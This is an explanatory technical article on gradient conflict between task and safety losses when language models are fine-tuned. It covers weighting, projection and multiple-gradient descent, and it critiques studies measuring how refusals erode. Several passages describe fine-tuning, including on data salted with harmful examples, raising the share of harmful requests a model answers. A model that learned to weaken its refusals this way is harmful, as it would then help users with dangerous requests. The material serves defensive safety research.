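# Gradient conflict between task performance and safety when a language model is fine-tuned on both

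## Two objectives, two gradients and one update

When developers train one neural network on two objectives at once, a small change to the parameters that improves one objective can make the other worse. This is called gradient conflict. For language models, the two objectives are often performance on a task and safe behaviour. Developers take a model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the work they want from it, such as solving school mathematics or writing database queries. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for five epochs (passes through the data). The share of harmful test requests that it answered rose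 from 1.5% to 7.6% after training on mathematics, and to 28.5% after training on database queries.

The straightforward remedy is to train on task and safety examples together and choose how much weight the safety examples get. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups argued that a fixed weight is not good enough and proposed correcting the update whenever the two objectives conflict. Researchers still disagree about whether such a correction gives more stable compliance than a well-chosen weight, and the disagreement depends on a small amount of mathematics.

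### Losses, gradients and steps

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its parameters determine those probabilities. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. The usual task loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token of the reference answer, averaged over the tokens. A reference token given probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one given probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

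The gradient of a loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to all the trainable parameters. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters θ the other way:

θ_new = θ − η·g

Here g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The training software estimates g from a random batch of examples, so g varies from step to step even when the model hardly changes. If the step is −ηd for some other vector d, a loss with gradient g changes by about −η⟨g, d⟩, where the inner product ⟨g, d⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The loss falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. This first-order estimate is reliable only for small steps.

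The safety loss comes in three main forms. The trainer can pair harmful requests with written refusals and apply cross-entropy to them, as for the task. The trainer can instead keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning and penalise departures from it on harmful requests. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and so carries more information than the single token a written refusal gives at each position. At the start of training the model and its copy are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero. No conflict can therefore appear until task training has moved the model. The third form is used in reinforcement learning, where there is no reference answer. The model produces its own responses or actions, a reward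 scores the task, a separate penalty scores unsafe conduct, and the safety loss is the expected penalty.

Weighting joins the two losses into one:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + w·L_safety(θ)

The derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so the gradient of L is g_task + w·g_safety. Weighting the safety loss by w is therefore the same as weighting its gradient by w, and any method that adds a positive multiple of the safety gradient to the task gradient amounts to a rule for setting w at each step. Yi and colleagues call this weight ρ, while Zhang and colleagues multiply the safety loss by α and the task loss by 1 − α, which is equivalent to setting w = α/(1 − α) and rescaling the learning rate.

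### When the gradients oppose each other

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

cos(g_task, g_safety) = ⟨g_task, g_safety⟩ / (‖g_task‖·‖g_safety‖)

The double bars denote length. The cosine has the same sign as the inner product, but it leaves out the lengths, which matter a good deal.

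A model with only two parameters might have a task gradient of (4, 1) and a safety gradient of (−1, 1). Their inner product is −4 + 1 = −3, their lengths are about 4.12 and 1.41, and the cosine between them is about −0.51. With w = 1, the plain sum of the two gradients is (3, 2). The inner product of this sum with the safety gradient is −3 + 2 = −1, so a step against the sum raises the safety loss, even though the sum includes the safety gradient. The task gradient dominates the sum because it is about three times as long.

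Any weight w between 1.5 and 5.67 does better. The combined gradient is (4 − w, 1 + w), and its inner products with the task gradient, 17 − 3w, and with the safety gradient, 2w − 3, are both positive in that range.

| Weight w | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | −17η | +3η |
| 1 | (3, 2) | −14η | +η |
| 2 | (2, 3) | −11η | −η |
| 4 | (0, 5) | −5η | −5η |
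| 6 | (−2, 7) | +η | −9η |

The same holds in any number of dimensions. For two conflicting gradients, the weights on the safety loss that lower both losses run from |⟨g_task, g_safety⟩|/‖g_safety‖² to ‖g_task‖²/|⟨g_task, g_safety⟩|. The upper end is 1/cos² times the lower end, so the range is empty only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. This factor is 3.8 in the example and about 39 at a cosine of −0.16, the most negative value in Yi and colleagues' comparison of datasets.

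A conflict therefore does not by itself show that weighting fails. Whether directly summing conflicting gradients causes destructive interference depends on the weight, though *NeuronGuard* (2026), a proposal for safety training that survives later fine-tuning, makes the stronger claim that it does. Yu and colleagues call conflicting gradients "not detrimental on their own", since averaging them still lowers the average loss. They hypothesize that damage occurs when conflicting gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high, meaning that the loss bends so sharply that the first-order estimate is wrong within a single step.

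A fixed weight can fall outside the suitable range because the range moves as the gradients change length. On a logarithmic scale, the range is centred on the ratio of the two lengths, ‖g_task‖/‖g_safety‖, which is 2.9 in the example. Suppose the model has learned most of the task and the task gradient has shrunk to a quarter of its length, (1, 0.25), without changing direction. The suitable range is now 0.375 to 1.42, and a weight of 2, which was suitable before, raises the task loss. If instead the safety gradient halves to (−0.5, 0.5), the range becomes 3 to 11.3, and the same weight raises the safety loss.

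A fixed weight can work even if some steps raise one of the losses, as long as the model is acceptable on both objectives by the end of training. If refusals weaken for a while, the safety gradient will often grow and correct them more strongly, though how well this works has to be tested. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight α for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task and marked, for each, the range that gave a useful gain on the task with limited damage to safety. The range was fairly wide for code and narrow for mathematics, and some of the ranges barely overlapped. (Their equation puts α on the safety loss, but they describe task performance as rising with α, so the direction of the scale is unclear.) This is good evidence that a weight tuned on one task may not transfer to another, but it does not show that a weight tuned for the task at hand does badly there.

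### Points where no step helps both

At some points in training, no small step improves both losses to first order, however the two gradients are weighted. Such points are Pareto-stationary, which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, define as meaning that some non-negative weights that add up to 1 make the weighted sum of the gradients zero. With two losses, this happens when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when at least one of them is zero.

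Pareto-stationarity is a weak condition. If the safety loss measures divergence from the starting model, its gradient is zero before training, so the starting model is already Pareto-stationary even though it has learned nothing of the task. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) distinguishes stationarity from Pareto optimality, which requires that no other setting of the parameters does at least as well on every loss and better on one. Every Pareto-optimal point is stationary, but a stationary point may not be Pareto-optimal. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, points out that even a Pareto solution may be unacceptable on a critical task. For example, a model that answers every harmful request could be Pareto-optimal if no other setting of the parameters makes it better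 at mathematics.

Any setting that truly minimises a weighted sum of the losses, with positive weights, is Pareto-optimal, because a setting that dominated it would have a smaller sum. Sener and Koltun's claim that minimising a weighted sum is valid only when the tasks do not compete therefore seems too strong. Chen and colleagues describe the real limit, which depends on the shape of the Pareto front, the curve of best available trade-offs. Where the front is concave, minimising a weighted sum finds only the endpoints and misses the compromises between them.

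Gradients can also conflict when the goals do not. Two goals conflict only if no policy, meaning a rule that assigns a response to each situation, can satisfy both. A single policy can solve mathematics problems and refuse requests for help with a crime, because no request in the data is both. If the two gradients conflict during such training, the cause is that both behaviours depend on the same parameters, and a better route through parameter space may avoid the damage. The goals themselves conflict if the task data contain harmful requests with compliant answers and the safety data contain the same requests with refusals. Raising the probability of one answer then lowers the probability of the other, and no correction of the update can change that, so someone has to decide which answer the model should give. The same conflict arises for an agent (a model that acts through software tools)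 if every available way of finishing its job breaks a rule.

Experiments often mix the two cases. Yi and colleagues add harmful examples to a sentiment-classification dataset, so part of the task loss opposes the safety loss. They then measure task accuracy only on the harmless part, which is compatible with refusing harmful requests. A method can therefore score well on both task accuracy and safety by failing to learn the harmful examples. A defender wants that result, but it doesn't show that the method can reconcile two legitimate objectives.

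### What the experiments train and what they count

Many of the experiments freeze most parameters. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 8, then B is 4,096 by 8, A is 8 by 4,096, and the number of trainable entries drops from 16.8 million to 65,536. Such a small update can still change behaviour a lot. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, and in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. LoRA also affects how to interpret a measured conflict, because the gradients are taken with respect to A and B, and their cosine can differ, even in sign, from the cosine between gradients with respect to the full matrix.

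The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Zhang and colleagues use requests from the HEx-PHI dataset and classify the answers with HarmBench. Yi and colleagues report a "harmful score", the percentage of answers to 1,000 BeaverTails requests that the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B flags as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues use "harmful score" to mean a GPT-4 rating from 1 to 5.

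Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are unsound because the prompts, the judge or the way of counting differ. The way of counting alone can greatly change the reported rate. If each attempt independently succeeds 2% of the time, at least one of 50 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time. Their analysis concerns attacks by prompting, but fine-tuning studies rely on the same kinds of prompts and judges. Differences within one study under one protocol are therefore much more trustworthy than differences between studies.

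### Four tests of stable compliance

Compliance is stable if it persists when the weight, the random seed, the length of training and the situation change. A low attack success rate at the end of one training run is weak evidence of that.

Varying the weight shows whether a method's results depend on a lucky choice. Methods that correct the update also have their own settings. Yi and colleagues keep the weight ρ on the safety gradient, and Zhang and colleagues choose how many directions to protect. A fair comparison also varies these settings and tunes the plain weighted sum just as carefully.

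The random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of A, among other things. Repeated runs with different seeds show how much of a difference between methods is due to chance. Even without that variation, a 4% rate measured on 1,000 requests has a margin of sampling error of about ±1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so a one-point gap between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

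Longer training can make a model less safe even when its training data includes safety examples. When Zhang and colleagues mixed safety examples into the database-query data at a fixed weight, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 20.0% of harmful requests after five epochs and 38.5% after twenty.

A safety gradient carries information only about the examples used to compute it, so unseen situations are the hardest test. Yi and colleagues use only 100 examples in their standard set-up, and the method of Zhang and colleagues uses one. Both groups worked with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and scored single answers to harmful requests. The algebra above applies to a model of any size, including one that acts as an agent, but a safety loss built from refusals contains no information about whether an agent should delete a file or use a password it has found.

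## Measurements of how often task and safety gradients oppose each other

Several research groups have measured the angle between task and safety gradients in open language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they disagree about whether the gradients conflict when the training data is harmless. Yi and colleagues found no conflict on such data, while Zhang and colleagues found frequent conflict on mathematics and code. If conflict appears only when someone has put harmful examples into the training data, correcting the gradient update mainly protects against sabotage, and filtering the data might work as well. If conflict also appears with harmless data, it affects every developer who fine-tunes a model.

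### Cosines on harmless and harmful data

Yi and colleagues replaced increasing proportions of a harmless dataset with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. At each proportion, they measured the cosine between the task gradient and the safety gradient.

| Harmful share of the data | Measured cosine | Straight line between the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 | −0.025 |
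| 50% | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.13 | −0.115 |
| 100% | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The last column is calculated from the fact that the gradient on a mixed dataset is the weighted average of the gradients on its harmless and harmful parts. Its inner product with the safety gradient therefore changes linearly with the harmful share, and so does the cosine if the gradient lengths stay the same. The measured values fall a little faster than this. That would happen if harmful examples had longer gradients, or if the two parts partly cancelled and left a shorter average. Mixing explains most of the trend, so the table's two main findings are that the cosine was about zero on harmless data and −0.16 on harmful data.

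By default, Yi and colleagues train Gemma-3-4B-IT, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on 1,000 examples of SST2, a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They train rank-8 LoRA matrices in batches of 10 for ten epochs, or 1,000 steps. They do not say which model, safety loss or training step the cosines in the table come from, and they give no error bars. In a run with 25% harmful data, they tracked the cosine throughout training, and it stayed negative.

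Zhang and colleagues tracked the cosine between the task and safety gradients step by step in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of data: harmful requests with compliant answers, school mathematics, and database queries. The gradients from the harmful data conflicted strongly with the safety gradients. For mathematics and database queries, the cosine oscillated around zero and was negative more often than not. At the steps where it was positive, task training would have strengthened refusals. They present these results as curves, without an average or a count of conflicting steps.

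*NeuronGuard* adds a measurement on SST2 without harmful examples, the same harmless task that Yi and colleagues use by default. It trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rank-32 LoRA and reports conflict "in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps", again without a percentage. Its safety loss trains the model to refuse harmful requests both normally and with the 5% of neurons in each layer that best indicate a harmful request switched off. It also keeps the output probabilities with and without those neurons close together. A model that has never trained under these conditions has a lot to learn, so the resulting gradient may point in a different direction from one that only preserves existing refusals.

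Conflict can also be rare. COX-Q, a study of reinforcement learning in simulated navigation, found a conflict rate below 10% for the gradients that guide which actions the system tries. Its setting is closer to an agent's situation than those of the other studies, because the system acts and the safety signal concerns its actions. The result is limited evidence about language models, though, and none of the language-model measurements above involves tool use.

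### What a cosine near zero means

A cosine of −0.05 may be much further from zero than chance would produce in a high-dimensional space, though it would be unremarkable in two or three dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is about 0.0003 for 10 million trainable parameters and 0.00001 for 8 billion. Compared with random directions, both −0.05 and the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues interpret as an absence of conflict are many standard deviations from zero.

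That yardstick is too strict, because gradients are not spread evenly over all directions. If most of their variation lies in 400 directions, the standard deviation from chance alone is 1/√400, or 0.05, however many parameters the model has. Researchers need to compare a small cosine with the spread over many batches and seeds to tell whether it reflects more than chance. Comparing it with the cosine for an unrelated pair of tasks would also help, since two tasks with no bearing on safety might have a similar cosine.

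Noise also pulls the measured cosine towards zero. The gradient of one batch is the full-dataset gradient plus an error that depends on which examples the batch contains. Suppose the full-dataset gradient accounts for 10% of the squared length of the task batch's gradient and 25% of the safety batch's. If the errors are independent, the expected cosine is roughly the true cosine multiplied by √(0.10 × 0.25), or 0.16. A true cosine of −0.4 would then be measured as about −0.06. With larger batches, the measured cosine would be more negative even if the model and the data stayed the same.

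The same noise makes the share of conflicting steps hard to interpret. If the cosine averages 0.02 and varies from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 34% of steps conflict (assuming a normal distribution). If it averages exactly zero, half of the steps conflict. Yi and colleagues' near-zero value on harmless data is therefore compatible with the many conflicting steps in *NeuronGuard*. A method that corrects the update at every negative cosine would often be responding to random variation between batches.

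The effect of a small cosine between the task and safety gradients depends on how consistent its sign is. When the cosine is −0.05, a step down the task gradient raises the safety loss about 5% as much as a step of the same length directly up the safety gradient. Over 1,000 such steps of constant length, the increases add up to the effect of 50 steps directly up the safety gradient. If the sign is random instead, most of the increases and decreases cancel, and the typical net change is equivalent to less than two such direct steps. The average cosine over training, reported with its uncertainty, is therefore more informative than a count of steps with a negative cosine.

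Even an accurately measured cosine between the task and safety gradients can be a poor guide to the effect of a training step, because the usual optimisers do not move exactly against the gradient. Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use AdamW, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. For the task gradient (4, 1) and the safety gradient (−1, 1), the cosine is −0.51, but AdamW's first step follows (1, 1), whose inner product with the safety gradient is zero. The inner product of the safety gradient with the step actually taken predicts the change in the safety loss.

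### Why the results on harmless data differ

The tasks are an obvious difference. An SST2 answer is a single label, so learning to produce it may barely change how a model responds to harmful requests. Mathematical solutions and database queries are longer and require more change. But task data alone can't fully explain the results, because *NeuronGuard* found frequent conflict on SST2.

The safety losses differ as well, and they can produce conflict for reasons that have little to do with danger. Yi and colleagues' preferred loss measures divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, and its gradient is zero until training moves the model. Suppose the first step moves the parameters by −ηg, where g is the task gradient. To a good approximation, the safety gradient at the new point is

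g_safety ≈ −ηFg

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities on the safety prompts respond to small changes in the parameters. If the next task gradient is still close to g, its inner product with the safety gradient is about −η·gᵀFg. This is never positive, because gᵀFg measures the size of a change. A conflict therefore appears as soon as task training changes the model's output on the safety prompts in any way, even if only the wording changes harmlessly, because the penalty resists further movement in the same direction.

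If the table's cosines come from this loss, the 0.02 on harmless data suggests that SST2 hardly altered the responses to harmful requests. The cosines may instead come from cross-entropy on written refusals, which Yi and colleagues also tried in other experiments. That loss has a different bias, because its gradient favours the exact words of the reference answer even if the model already refuses in other words. The safety example that Zhang and colleagues use in their method is a short apology followed by advice to follow security guidelines. Training on step-by-step mathematics makes long worked answers more likely and short apologies less likely, so some of the opposition they measured could be a conflict of style. Comparing the mathematics gradient with the gradient from short, polite answers to harmless questions would show how much.

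The groups may also have measured different parameters. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they trained LoRA matrices or the whole model. Yi and colleagues used LoRA, which starts with B at zero and A random. At the start, the gradient with respect to A is therefore zero, and the gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. With rank 8, the cosine then depends on the two full gradients only along eight random directions. The inner product of the two B gradients, averaged over many draws of A, is proportional to the inner product of the full gradients, but a single draw can give a different sign.

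Batch size may also contribute to the disagreement. Yi and colleagues use task batches of 10, and Zhang and colleagues use 64. The larger batch should reduce noise in the task gradient and leave a cosine further from zero. Zhang and colleagues' method computes the safety gradient from one example, but they do not say how many examples they used to measure the cosines. Because the studies also differ in model, task, safety loss and parameters, the disagreement cannot be attributed to any one difference. Measuring both safety losses on one model and one set of harmless tasks, over several seeds, would narrow down the cause.

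### How concentrated the safety gradient is

Zhang and colleagues explain the conflict by the shape of the gradients. The gradient for a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and a singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple pieces, each with its own direction and a strength σ. The share of the gradient's energy in the strongest k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (sum of all σ²)

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they obtained these shares:

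| Strongest directions | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 45% | 35% |
| 20 | 92% | 60% | 50% |
| 100 | 96% | 77% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 80% |

The top ten directions held a similar share of the safety gradient's energy in the other two models, 88% in Mistral-7B and 90% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures must describe gradients for full weight matrices or something close to them, because a rank-8 LoRA matrix has at most eight non-zero singular values.

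They also found that one safety example gives nearly the same main directions as a full batch. On their measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1, the single example scored above 0.8 in Llama. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two unrelated sets of ten directions would score about 0.002, and two unrelated sets of 1,000 would score about 0.24.

The safety gradient's concentration in a few directions makes it easier to estimate, but does not imply that it conflicts with the task gradient. A task gradient could have almost no component along the ten main safety directions, or a large component that helps safety. Concentration also may not be specific to safety. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one term per token, so examples with similar wording contribute similar terms and produce a few strong directions. Refusals tend to be short and formulaic, which could explain the concentration.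 Equally repetitive answers unrelated to safety would be a fairer comparison than mathematics or code.

### Whether conflict causes the loss of safety

Yi and colleagues argue that gradient conflict is the root cause of simpler defences failing. Their evidence is that models become less safe as the share of harmful examples rises and the cosine between the gradients falls. But harmful examples teach harmful answers directly, and they would lower the cosine even if gradient conflict had no further effect on safety. The correlation therefore supports using the cosine as a warning sign, but it can't separate the effect of conflict from the effect of the data.

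Yi and colleagues' own figures fit the explanation only loosely. Without any defence, the harmful score reached 34.9% with 5% harmful data, 51.0% with 10%, and 53.8% with 25%. Linear interpolation between the cosines measured at 0% and 25% gives about 0.01 at 5%. If the true value is near that, much of the damage appeared when there was almost no conflict on average. The average may hide strong conflict in some steps, since about 40% of batches of ten contain at least one harmful example when 5% of the data is harmful. Yi and colleagues would need to report the cosine for each batch to settle this.

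*When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) provides a more direct test by avoiding the samples that conflict most with safety. In one case, this lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2%. Those samples therefore seem to cause a disproportionate share of the damage, but the model still answered over half of the harmful requests without them.

A filtering experiment can show that the removed samples matter. Showing that they matter because of their gradients requires a control that removes the same number of samples at random, and preferably another that removes samples matched for subject and length. One possible explanation for the damage that remains after filtering is that samples below the threshold conflict weakly but consistently, with effects that add up over many steps.

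The alternative that *When Safety Routing Breaks* considers is generic drift: fine-tuning moves the parameters away from the values that safety training gave them, and refusals weaken even if the task does not pull specifically against safety. The difference is visible in the second-order estimate of the safety loss after a total movement Δ:

L_safety(θ + Δ) ≈ L_safety(θ) + ⟨g_safety, Δ⟩ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

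H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature. Gradient conflict at the start of training affects the middle term. If the starting model is near a minimum of the safety loss, g_safety is small and the middle term contributes little. The last term is then positive for almost any parameter change that affects the safety loss, and doubling the change quadruples the term. A task could therefore seriously damage safety even if the cosine between its gradient and the safety gradient is exactly zero at the start.

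Drift can itself lead to conflict. Once the model has moved by Δ from such a minimum, the safety gradient at its new position is roughly HΔ, which opposes further movement in the same direction. A negative cosine in the middle of training may therefore result from earlier drift. A filter that ranks the samples once, before training, cannot detect this, but a correction that measures the safety gradient again at every step can, at least for the behaviour its safety examples cover. This is a reason to prefer correcting updates to filtering data once, but not to prefer it to a weighted sum, which also uses the current safety gradient at every step.

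Researchers could separate the explanations by moving a model's weights in random directions, by the same distance as in fine-tuning, and comparing how many refusals are lost in each case. If the random movement did as much damage, the direction of the task gradient would hardly matter. If it did almost none, the simplest form of the generic drift explanation would be wrong.

### Skipping the attention heads that conflict most

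Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, intervened on the parameters instead of the data. They studied the reverse problem, in which safety training damages general ability. Before any training, they computed two gradients for each attention head, one of the many small components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One gradient came from 500 harmful prompts and the other from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They covered only the query projections, one of several types of weight matrix in an attention layer.

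Each head received a conflict score:

C = (1 − cos)/2 × exp(R_ability − R_safety)

The two R terms are rankings, between 0 and 1, of how much the model's MMLU accuracy and its refusals change when the researchers switch the head off. A head scores high if its gradients oppose each other and general ability depends on it more than refusals do.

The score may reflect this dependence more than conflict. The exponential factor ranges from 0.37 to 2.72. If the cosines of single heads were as small as those in Yi and colleagues' table, the other factor would range only from 0.49 to 0.58. Single heads could well have larger cosines, and Cai and colleagues report that the product of the two factors predicted the loss of ability better than either factor alone. But they calculated the correlations from four groups of heads per model, and with four points, even a correlation of 0.95 barely reaches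 the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The training experiment is more informative. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 safety examples, applying LoRA to all heads, a random quarter of them, or the quarter with the highest or lowest scores. The table gives percentages averaged over three seeds. Ability is the mean accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and safety is the mean rate of resisting harmful requests on three tests.

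| Model and measure | Before training | All heads | Random quarter | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ability | 66.1 | 36.8 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 67.2 | 90.6 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ability | 76.9 | 49.9 | 70.5 | 54.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safety | 57.3 | 88.7 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ability | 35.5 | 26.1 | 30.9 | 19.3 | 32.5 |
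| Mistral-7B, safety | 50.1 | 73.0 | 66.1 | 70.2 | 65.1 |

Training the highest-scoring heads was much worse for ability than training random ones in Qwen and Mistral, and slightly worse in Llama, so location clearly matters. But most of the method's benefit comes from training fewer heads. In Llama, going from all heads to a random quarter preserved 21 points of ability, and choosing the lowest-scoring quarter preserved another 3.5. The corresponding figures are 20.6 and 2.8 points in Qwen, and 4.8 and 1.7 in Mistral. One would expect this pattern if the amount of change caused much of the loss in ability, as in generic drift, although training fewer heads also removes any conflict in the heads left untrained. In Qwen and Mistral, training fewer heads also reduced safety somewhat.

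Skipping heads can therefore show that some parts of a model are more sensitive than others, but not that conflict makes them so, because the score combines conflict with sensitivity. The pattern of conflict also depends on the data, since it changed when Cai and colleagues changed the domain of the ability questions.

They came closest to isolating conflict by retraining the highest-scoring heads with gradient projection, which removes from one gradient the component that opposes the other. They took the ability gradient from the same MMLU questions. Average ability rose from 19.3% to 34.9% in Mistral, almost its level before training, and from 56.0% to 62.0% in Llama, but only from 54.8% to 55.7% in Qwen. Safety barely changed in any of the three models.

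The results on the separate tests explain the difference. In all three models, the two multiple-choice scores returned to about their original level or above it, but the mathematics scores mostly did not recover. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 91.0% before safety training to 36.2% without projection and 39.4% with it. In examples from models trained on all heads or on the highest-scoring ones, the models had stopped writing out their working and gave only an answer, which was sometimes wrong. This may be one reason the mathematics scores stayed low.

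This is fairly good evidence that conflict with the MMLU gradient contributed to the loss on multiple-choice tests. It would be stronger if Cai and colleagues said whether their projection also adds the MMLU gradient to the update, as Yu and colleagues' original method does, because adding it would also train the model on MMLU questions. The mathematics results show how narrow the protection can be, and the same may be true of protection for a safety gradient.

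## How projection and multiple-gradient descent choose an update

Gradient projection and multiple-gradient descent both combine the task gradient and the safety gradient, taken at the model's current parameters, into one update. Researchers developed them for other purposes, such as engineering design and training one network on several vision tasks. Both methods rely on the first-order estimate that a step of −ηd changes a loss with gradient g by about −η⟨g, d⟩. The methods differ on the example from the first section, where the task gradient is (4, 1) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Setting d to the plain sum of these gradients, (3, 2), raises the safety loss.

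### Projecting a gradient away from its opponent

PCGrad, the method of Yu and colleagues, leaves the gradients alone when their inner product is zero or positive. When it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. For the task gradient, the formula is

g_task′ = g_task − (⟨g_task, g_safety⟩ / ‖g_safety‖²)·g_safety

The result is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a step against it leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. In the example, the fraction is −3/2, so the projected task gradient is (4, 1) + 1.5·(−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5). Its inner product with the original task gradient is 12.5, so the task loss still falls, but by 12.5η instead of 17η.

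One-sided projection stops there and makes safety the protected objective. It prevents first-order damage to safety but does not improve it. To improve safety, a trainer can add the safety gradient with some weight ρ, as Yi and colleagues do. With ρ = 1, the update becomes (1.5, 3.5), which lowers the task loss by 9.5η and the safety loss by 2η.

PCGrad is symmetric. It also projects the safety gradient away from the original task gradient, which gives (−1, 1) + (3/17)·(4, 1), or about (−0.29, 1.18). The sum of the two projected gradients is about (2.21, 3.68), and a step against it lowers the task loss by 12.5η and the safety loss by 1.47η. With two conflicting gradients, each loss falls by the amount it would have fallen in a step along its own gradient, multiplied by 1 − cos². This factor is 0.74 in the example and 0.97 at a cosine of −0.16. (Some versions average the projected gradients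 instead of adding them, which halves the step without changing its direction.)

Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad converges for two convex, differentiable losses. The proof assumes that the gradient of the summed loss changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move, and that the step size is at most 1/L. Training reaches either the minimum of the sum or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. There, both projections are zero and training stops, even if one gradient is a hundred times longer than the other. Yu and colleagues argue that noisy batches make exact opposition unlikely in practice. Because a language model's losses are not convex, the theorem serves as a check that the method is sensible but does not predict how fine-tuning will behave.

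A second theorem builds on their hypothesis that conflict does damage when the gradients also differ greatly in length and curvature is high. It gives sufficient conditions for one PCGrad step to leave the summed loss no higher than one plain step would. The first condition is

cos(g_task, g_safety) ≤ −2‖g_task‖‖g_safety‖ / (‖g_task‖² + ‖g_safety‖²)

The right-hand side is −1 for gradients of equal length and approaches zero as their lengths diverge. In the example it is −0.61, so the cosine of −0.51 does not meet the condition. At a cosine of −0.16, one gradient would have to be more than 12 times as long as the other to meet it.

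The second theorem also requires a step size of at least 2/L, which is twice the largest step that the convergence theorem allows. For a quadratic loss that meets the second theorem's conditions, a plain step of that size would not lower the sum. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage over a plain step that is too long to work, and lowering the learning rate would also fix that. PCGrad may still do better in other circumstances, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

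### The shortest combination of two gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, comes from Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*. It averages the gradients with non-negative weights that add up to 1, and chooses the weights that make the average as short as possible. For two gradients, this means choosing α between 0 and 1 to minimise

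‖α·g_task + (1 − α)·g_safety‖²

If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the origin, the possible averages form the line segment between their tips, and MGDA picks the point on the segment closest to the origin. The squared length is a quadratic function of α, so setting its derivative to zero gives the closed form that Sener and Koltun use:

α = ⟨g_safety − g_task, g_safety⟩ / ‖g_safety − g_task‖²

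α is clipped to the range [0, 1]. In the example, the difference between the gradients is (−5, 0), and α is 5/25 = 0.2. The update is 0.2·(4, 1) + 0.8·(−1, 1) = (0, 1), and a step against it lowers both losses by η.

The proof that MGDA lowers every loss is short. Let d be the shortest average and g any one of the gradients. Moving a fraction t of the way from d towards g gives another permissible average, which cannot be shorter than d:

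‖d + t(g − d)‖² = ‖d‖² + 2t⟨d, g − d⟩ + t²‖g − d‖² ≥ ‖d‖²

Subtracting ‖d‖², dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨d, g⟩ ≥ ‖d‖². A small step −ηd therefore lowers every loss by at least η‖d‖² to first order, unless d is zero, which means the point is Pareto-stationary. Fiorini, Duvigneau and Désidéri (2014), in *Optimization of an Unsteady System Governed by PDEs*, show that all the losses fall by the same amount to first order when the limits on the weights do not affect the solution. This condition always holds for two conflicting gradients.

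Lowering both losses by the same absolute amount favours the objective with the shorter gradient. A step along the task gradient alone would have lowered the task loss by 17η, and a step along the safety gradient alone would have lowered the safety loss by 2η. MGDA achieves 6% of that reduction for the task and 50% for safety. The same bias applies when the gradients do not conflict. If the safety gradient were (1, 1), the formula would give a negative α, which MGDA would set to 0, so the update would follow the safety gradient alone.

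This bias protects safety only while the safety gradient is shorter. A model that already refuses reliably tends to have a short safety gradient, so MGDA gives safety most of the weight and learns the task slowly. If training has damaged the refusals and the task is nearly learned, the task gradient may be shorter, and MGDA then gives the task most of the weight when safety most needs repair. If the safety loss measures divergence from the starting model, its gradient starts at zero, so MGDA never takes a first step. PCGrad does not have this problem, because a zero gradient does not conflict with the task gradient.

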